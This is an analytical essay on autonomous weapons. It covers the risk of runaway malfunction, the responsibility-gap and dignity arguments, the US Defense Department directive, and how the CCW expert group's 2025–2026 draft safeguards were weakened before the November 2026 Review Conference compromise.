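Refusal would probably not have saved the two wounded soldiers. Nobody ordered the gun to attack them, and the software that classified them as targets would also have classified the attack as acceptable. A more modest kind of refusal could have helped. Devitt describes a drone that normally identifies targets using its own cameras, a human operator and separate intelligence reports. If it lost communications and had only its cameras, it might lack the information to justify an attack and have to withdraw. A gun designed this way would stop firing after losing its link, much as one with a keep-alive signal would.

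### Responsibility and dignity

If engineers built a gun that never malfunctioned, the danger of runaway weapons would not be a reason to object to it, but many critics would still object. Amnesty International and Access Now said their concerns about military AI "are not limited to the errors" that malfunctioning systems may cause (quoted in Yildirim, 2026, *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*). They were discussing large language models that suggest and rank targets, but the same idea appears in two older arguments about autonomous weapons.

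The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap. In outline:

1. It is wrong to use a weapon in war if nobody can justly be held accountable for the deaths it causes.
2. When an autonomous weapon chooses whom to kill, no human can justly be held accountable for that choice.
3. The weapon can't be accountable either, because it is not a moral agent.
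4. It is therefore wrong to use autonomous weapons in war.

The second premise is the most open to attack. Devitt sets out the usual conditions for blame. A person must have been free and able to make the decision, known enough, and been able to foresee the consequences. A programmer who made an honest mistake years ago may not meet these conditions, and neither may a commander who had no way of knowing about the mistake. But a commander who uses a gun knowing that such guns sometimes fail has chosen to risk other people's lives. We can blame a driver for setting out with bad brakes even if the driver didn't foresee which pedestrian the car would hit.

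The attack on Zaporizhzhia shows how many human choices can lie behind a machine's choice of target. Operators sent the drone to a petrol station. Its makers had trained it to recognise civilian targets, including fuel tanks, according to ČT24's *Ruský dron řízený AI zabil tři civilisty*. Both choices are easy to condemn, even if software picked the final target, but they were harder to uncover. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes that a missing antenna would not prove that the drone had chosen its own target, since it could have followed a programmed route. Investigators also needed the drone's unencrypted code.

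Even if everyone takes reasonable care, the gun could still kill the wrong person, and nobody may be responsible for the death. An army could name an officer to answer for every such death, but punishing an officer who did nothing wrong would make them a scapegoat. Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that some fatal car and aircraft accidents are nobody's fault either, and that this alone does not make cars or aircraft immoral. That reply works only if a machine that selects people to kill is relevantly like a car whose brakes fail.

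Another argument, associated with the philosopher Peter Asaro and the lawyer Christof Heyns, is about the dignity of the person killed. One version has this structure:

1. Killing someone without disrespecting their dignity requires a person who recognises the target as a human being and judges that there is sufficient reason to kill them.
2. An autonomous weapon only matches sensor readings to categories, and no person makes that judgement about the individual it attacks.
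3. Autonomous attacks on people therefore violate their dignity, even when a human soldier would lawfully have killed the same person.

This explains why some people would object to a gun in the minefield even if it worked flawlessly and killed only enemy soldiers. It also sets a demanding standard for approval. In a passage Devitt quotes, Asaro says that anyone who initiates lethal force must have enough time to deliberate, suitable training and good information, and must be accountable. An operator who approves a red dot after two seconds doesn't meet that standard.

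The main objection to the argument from dignity is that many accepted weapons also kill people whom nobody has recognised as individuals. An artillery crew that shells a trench 20 km away can't tell who is in it, and its victims hardly die with more dignity than those of an autonomous gun. A defender could answer that the crew at least knows there are people in the trench and decides to attack them, but a commander who sends an autonomous gun against an enemy position makes much the same decision. The argument is more convincing when the gun waits for days and kills somebody the commander had no particular reason to expect.

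Those in danger might also care more about surviving than about who makes the decision. If autonomous guns wrongly hit 50 people where soldiers would have hit 100, someone who prefers soldiers for the sake of dignity has to explain why another 50 people should be hit. They can accept that harm without contradicting themselves, but it is a large harm.

### What better reliability would change

Better engineering affects these arguments differently. If a gun runs away on one mission in a million rather than one in 1,000, the expected harm from runaways falls by a factor of 1,000, and the case for accepting a military disadvantage to prevent them becomes much weaker. But an army that carried out 1,000 times as many missions would face the same expected harm as before. An army would also have to demonstrate the lower rate, which takes millions of realistic tests.

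Greater reliability doesn't weaken the dignity argument, which concerns attacks that go as planned. Whether it weakens Sparrow's argument depends on the kind of reliability. If a gun only makes fewer mistakes, the question of who is responsible remains for each death it still causes. But if it also becomes so predictable that its commander can foresee whom it will attack, the commander meets the usual conditions for responsibility and the responsibility gap narrows. Accuracy doesn't guarantee this predictability, since a machine could make excellent decisions that nobody could predict.

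ČT24 reports that armies have required a person to confirm targets both to prevent failures and to make clear who is responsible. An army that valued human approval only for preventing failures would be right to drop it once machines failed rarely enough. But if the army valued it for making clear who is responsible, dropping it would be wrong even if the person almost never changed the outcome.

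### A ban, a rule of control or an engineering standard

Dubber and Lazar compare a single rogue weapon to an industrial accident, because its supplies eventually run out. They worry much more about military software that attacks computer networks, since it can copy itself and needs no ammunition. The industrial comparison is a good guide to the remedy, though it could sound callous to the two wounded soldiers. Factories manage the risk of accidents with guards, inspections and emergency stops, and authorities ban a process when no safeguard makes it tolerable.

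The malfunction argument most strongly supports an engineering standard. A weapon that can attack repeatedly should have a cut-off separate from its targeting software, and where little would be lost by disarming, it should disarm by default when it loses contact. Testers should try the cut-off in mud, cold and jamming as well as on a proving ground. People should also be able to see from a distance that a gun is disarmed, perhaps because its barrel has dropped and locked. A protected record of what the gun detected would help investigators find the fault before it recurs in other guns. These measures would cost an army fairly little.

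The danger of runaway weapons also supports requiring human control of some weapons. A person should approve each attack by a gun that targets people and can fire many times, if there is time to wait for approval. The sixth premise holds for the gun in the minefield, at least if the army can lay a cable or cover the position another way. It doesn't hold for defences against fast missiles, because a ship could be sunk while its crew waits for approval. Long-range drones fall in between. If a person can see the target before the link fails, it is reasonable to require approval by then. If nobody can, the case for control has to rest on limits to the area, the duration and the kinds of target.

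The danger of runaway weapons does not justify a ban on all autonomous weapons. The argument rests on expected harm, so it is a weak reason to ban a weapon that can destroy only mortar shells and has a crew beside it. It comes closest to justifying a ban on weapons that, like the gun in the minefield, target people, stay armed for days, keep attacking after they lose contact and stand where nobody can reach them. Even that ban would depend on how often such weapons fail and how much harm they do. A government that relied on this argument alone would have to reconsider the ban if engineers could show that the risk had become small enough. A permanent ban would need a reason that applies even to weapons that work properly.

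## What states require and what they have refused to agree

Governments have put some of these safeguards in writing. A US directive comes close to requiring a weapon to stop when something goes wrong, but it applies only to the American armed forces. The 128 parties to the CCW have agreed on a broader set, but it isn't binding and is weaker in several ways than the draft they were discussing in December 2025.

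### The American directive

Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires an autonomous weapon to finish an engagement within the time its commander and operators intended. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from an operator before continuing. Designers must also minimise failures that could lead to unintended engagements. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Sari, 2026) cites the version of 25 January 2023, so the Pentagon had apparently not replaced it by 2026.

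For the gun in the minefield, the duty to stop or get an operator's permission would work much like a keep-alive signal. Once its link is dead, the gun can't get permission, so it would have to stop. Another computer could send a keep-alive signal, but it couldn't give this permission because, as Sari points out, the directive defines an operator as a person.

The word "engagement" may be the weak point. If each one-second or so burst at a moving figure counts as a separate engagement, a gun could fire 30 bursts in ten minutes, complete every engagement on time and never have to stop. A commander could avoid this by treating a whole night's watch as one engagement, but then the limit would be as long as the night. The gun also has to detect that it is no longer doing what its operators intended, which it can't do if its target filter is corrupted.

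The duty to minimise failures covers more kinds of fault but sets no numerical limit. A manufacturer could claim to have minimised a risk of one runaway in 1,000 missions because reducing it further would have cost too much.

A department can also rewrite its own directive, and some senators want to set limits in law. In June 2026 the Senate's draft defence bill proposed banning the use of AI or autonomous technology to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The proposal followed concerns linked to the AI company Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). A separate Senate bill, US Congress' *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do "once activated", so switching a weapon on would not count as controlling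 its later attacks.

Much depends on what "appropriate" means. A commander who approves every shot clearly exercises judgment, but arguably so does one who sets a boundary and a timer and then leaves, so it is unclear whether the draft bill would have kept the gun out of the minefield.

### The December draft, applied to the gun

The international draft of 18 December 2025 is more specific. The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) had agreed its wording only provisionally, with no part settled until the whole text was. The draft prohibits some uses outright, but most of the practical safeguards are measures that states "should" take.

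One prohibition covers weapons whose effects in an attack people can't anticipate and limit as IHL requires. The test probably concerns what a commander could expect when deciding to use the weapon, so it may not ban the gun in the minefield, even though nobody expected the gun to fire at the wounded and nobody can now limit what it does. Singapore's delegate argued at the group's final session that the legal standard is forward-looking and does not require perfect prediction, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). If the gun runs away on one mission in 1,000, its commander can still anticipate what it will normally do. The prohibition would be much more useful if the commander knew that the link failed there every afternoon and that the gun carried on without it.

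The draft also recommends limiting the scale of an operation, including its duration, its area and the number of engagements a weapon may carry out by itself. The limit on engagements would help most with a fast gun, because a time limit may not restrain it at all. If the gun from the worked example may fire only five bursts before a person renews its permission, a runaway causes 0.5 expected casualties rather than 3, however fast it fires. But the draft gives no figures, so an army could allow all 30 bursts.

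Another clause is meant to keep a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, for instance by learning as it operates. This would rule out a gun that revises its targeting criteria overnight. It would not stop a gun that learned during training to fire at movement, because its mission parameters would not change in the field. A corrupted target filter is harder to classify because a fault has changed the gun's behaviour, and the clause may cover only changes that the system makes by design.

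Another clause recommends a defined perimeter, which would not protect people inside it, but the same clause would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objects". Read literally, that phrase rules out people as targets, so an army that followed it could not have set the gun to shoot at soldiers. The phrase may have offered more protection than any other in the draft to anyone lying near the gun.

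The draft also requires states to have internal mechanisms for investigating incidents that may violate IHL. This requirement probably would not cover an accident in a peacetime exercise, like the one at Lohatlha. It also would not require a state that investigates an incident to warn other states whose armies use guns with the same flaw.

### What "and/or" permits

Under the clause most relevant to minefields, states should ensure that autonomous weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate" a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralization. An army can therefore comply with a stop command, an automatic mechanism, or both.

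An army that relied on a stop command could put the gun in the minefield and plausibly claim to have followed the clause, since its operators could switch the gun off within seconds whenever the radio worked. The clause doesn't require deactivation to work under jamming or after a fault, although a critic could argue that the gun no longer complies once the link drops, because nobody can deactivate it then. A manufacturer could demonstrate deactivation on a test range with a good connection.

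Relying on the automatic mechanism might not be much better. The draft sets no deadline for it, since "in a timely manner" seems to apply only to deactivation. A lenient reader might count the gun's battery running down as such a mechanism. The UN rules on scattered anti-personnel mines are stricter because they set deadlines and maximum failure rates.

Suppose that when a gun runs away, the stop command fails one time in ten and an automatic cut-off fails one time in 60. The draft allows a gun with either safeguard, so it allows a failure rate of one in ten. Requiring both would reduce that to one in 600 if the failures are independent. In the minefield, where the stop command has already failed, a gun with both safeguards would still have a 59 in 60 chance of disarming when its cut-off was due.

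The "or" is defensible. A ship's crew can cut the power to their own missile defences and would not want a self-destruct charge on deck. A drone that explodes on its target may be out of radio contact for most of its flight. Requiring both safeguards on both weapons would add cost or danger for little benefit. But a narrower rule could require an automatic cut-off on weapons that can attack repeatedly and may end up where neither a signal nor a person can reach them.

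### What the final text lost

The group rewrote much of this during 2026. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a draft report from 7 July and a revised one from 3 September, the day before the group adopted the final version by consensus. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria's delegate said that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text.

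| Provision | What happened to it by September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban on use if effects can't be anticipated and limited | In the July draft, and apparently still there hours before adoption |
| Duty not to make or stockpile weapons that can't comply with IHL | Deleted by 3 September |
| Limits on area and duration | Still under discussion in the final week, without figures |
| Limit on the number of engagements | Missing by the final week, when the ICRC and several states asked for its return |
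| Restriction to military objects | Gone by July |
| No significant changes to mission parameters by the weapon itself | A rule about mission parameters apparently remained hours before adoption |
| Timely deactivation and/or an automatic mechanism | Not among the deletions that Human Rights Watch lists |
| References to design and development, and to ethics | Cut from the final text |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Absent in December, added by July, cut from the final text |

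That Human Rights Watch doesn't list the deactivation clause as a loss is some evidence that it survived, but its wording may have changed.

For runaway weapons, the most important loss is probably "reliability". According to the ICRC, the July draft required that a weapon identify, select and engage targets in an adequately predictable and reliable way. "Adequately" left a lot open. A speaker from Nottingham University complained that the standard was unclear and suggested defining reliability as the probability that a weapon functions correctly. Other governments could then have asked an army for that probability. The army would struggle to prove a very low failure rate, but having to state a figure would at least show how much testing supported it.

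The Chair told a preparatory meeting the following week that the final text requires people to be able to understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. Understanding a weapon is useful but doesn't make it reliable. If a gun runs away on one mission in 1,000, it will still do so when its commander knows the risk.

Leaving out design and development creates a similar problem, because a commander can set a timer or choose where to put the gun, but only a designer can give it a trigger switch that is separate from its targeting software.

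The final text also has a narrower legal scope. Human Rights Watch objects that it covers only IHL rather than all international law, while the Chair referred to "international law applicable in armed conflict". Under either description, a sentry gun on a peaceful border might fall outside the text. The ICRC warns that police and other security forces, as well as armed forces, might use autonomous weapons that target people, although human rights law generally allows police and security forces to use force only as a last resort.

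A weapon that attacks a "specific group of targets" seems to fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. According to the United Nations transcript, the Chair clarified the definition hours before adoption, explaining that the people planning the attack must have chosen the group themselves, for example a particular enemy formation. A weapon that picks its own targets within a category still counts as autonomous. The gun in the minefield would count, because "anything that moves" is a category.

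Consensus gave reluctant states a great deal of influence over these changes. According to the United Nations transcript of the 3 September debate, Norway's delegate called the revised draft a "razor-thin landing zone" and warned that Norway would find it hard to accept anything weaker. The draft had already lost "explainability" but still contained predictability, reliability and traceability. It later lost those three as well, and Norway still joined the consensus.

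### The dispute over constant control

Delegates spent much of the final week debating whether to write "human judgment and control" or "control and human judgment". Israel objected to the first wording because it could suggest that people must control a weapon continuously while it operates. It preferred the second, which the Chair had proposed. In Israel's view, people can exercise judgment when they design a weapon, plan a mission or decide to activate it.

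Singapore raised a similar objection to a proposal that people should "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout" a weapon's operation. Its delegate gave the example of air defence, where people may have no time to intervene.

The objection is much weaker for the gun in the minefield, because the proposed phrase describes exactly what the gun's operators lost when the link failed. The phrase need not require anyone to watch the gun all night. An automatic cut-off could arguably satisfy it, because the cut-off carries out a decision that a person made beforehand.

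The two sides may be closer on this point than the argument over wording suggests. The ICRC's delegate agreed that IHL doesn't necessarily require direct human control over a weapon. In the ICRC's view, it requires people to control the weapon's effects in a particular attack, according to the United Nations transcript. Turkey likewise accepted references to control on the understanding that they did not require constant direct control in every phase of use.

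The larger disagreement is about whether states must adopt the safeguards. Canada's delegate said the listed measures were not existing obligations and did not all have to be applied together. An army that took this view might give the gun a boundary but no cut-off. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, feared that the measures would become an "optional menu". The ICRC insisted that all of them were necessary and pointed out that some were already weak, because they require only that users be able to limit a weapon, not that they do so. A gun with a working timer would meet that requirement even if nobody had set the timer.

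Sri Lanka objected to the words "as feasible", which the draft of 3 September had added to a paragraph on human judgment. Its delegate worried that a state might leave weapons unmonitored in intense fighting and claim that monitoring was not feasible. Under heavy jamming, for example, an army could claim an exception just when a runaway weapon is most likely and its operators are least able to stop it.

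### Why some states don't want a treaty

Opponents of a treaty often argue that the law already covers autonomous weapons. Russia told the preparatory meeting that international humanitarian law applies to them fully, that it had heard no convincing argument for further restrictions, and that these weapons could reduce the harm of war. It called human control important but wanted each state to decide how to exercise it, according to the United Nations transcript.

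The possibility of reducing harm deserves to be taken seriously. In a resolution at its previous session, the UN General Assembly also recognised that emerging technologies could help to protect civilians in certain circumstances. Leaving the method of control to each state is harder to defend, because two armies could both claim to control their guns even if one army's guns disarm when their link fails and the other's keep firing.

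Turkey went further and said the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument or the basis for one. It joined the consensus on the understanding that the word "must" in the text reflected only obligations each state already had. It also wanted to protect weapons research and avoid any duty to share source code or training data. These are real commercial and security interests, but withholding code and data makes a shared software flaw harder for anyone outside the manufacturer to find.

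The United States' reasons are less clear from its recorded statements. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that Lex International, a philanthropic group in Geneva, names the United States, Russia, India and Israel as key opponents of negotiations. In the debate of 3 September, the American delegate objected to a sentence implying that IHL applies in the same way whatever technology an army uses, because weapons such as mines and incendiary devices have rules of their own. This is legally correct, but it also supports the case for new rules, because a gun that can stay dangerous after its operators lose control of it may need its own rules just as mines do.

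Austria wanted a treaty partly because it would provide legal clarity. Its delegate warned that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine international law, and said another mandate just to discuss the subject would settle nothing.

The ICRC considered even the July draft too weak as a treaty, but strong enough to start negotiations. It proposed banning autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". This wording is close to the mine treaties' definition of an anti-personnel mine. The ban would directly cover the gun in the minefield, regardless of how often the gun fails.

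For other weapons, the ICRC proposed allowing attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It gave the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to civilian use. A person may learn that the bus has changed its role, but an autonomous weapon that searches for that type of bus could still attack it. Tanks rarely become civilian, so limiting attacks to objects like these would make such mistakes less likely.

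### The Review Conference

The final report left the decision to the CCW's Review Conference, which meets every five years and opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three organisations, including Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, asked states for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. Russia wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion.

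States reached a compromise early on 21 November. The experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on how IHL applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028 they are to recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol, Anews reports. States may therefore spend two years agreeing on a requirement for automatic cut-offs and then decide not to make it legally binding.

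Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. But UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity, according to Anews, and urged states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. Nicole van Rooijen, who leads Stop Killer Robots, said the delay put civilians at risk. Her coalition also complained that states had shut observers out of many discussions.

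These critics could point to growing support for a treaty. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties willing to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. By early September, it counted 70 of the 128 parties, or 55%, in favour of negotiations. Halfway through the conference, it counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). These are the campaign's own figures and may not all measure the same commitment. A majority is also not enough to secure a mandate, because the CCW decides by consensus and one party can block what all the others support.

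The UN General Assembly, by contrast, can adopt a resolution by vote. In October, its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution in which 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument, compared with the 98 that supported binding rules in Geneva. The difference may be due partly to the wording, since "an instrument" need not be a treaty, and partly to the Assembly's larger membership.

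Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots suggested the Assembly as another place to begin negotiations if the CCW could not reach consensus. Russia has called discussion in other forums counterproductive. Negotiations launched by the Assembly could go ahead without Russian or American consent, but the resulting treaty would bind either country only if it joined.
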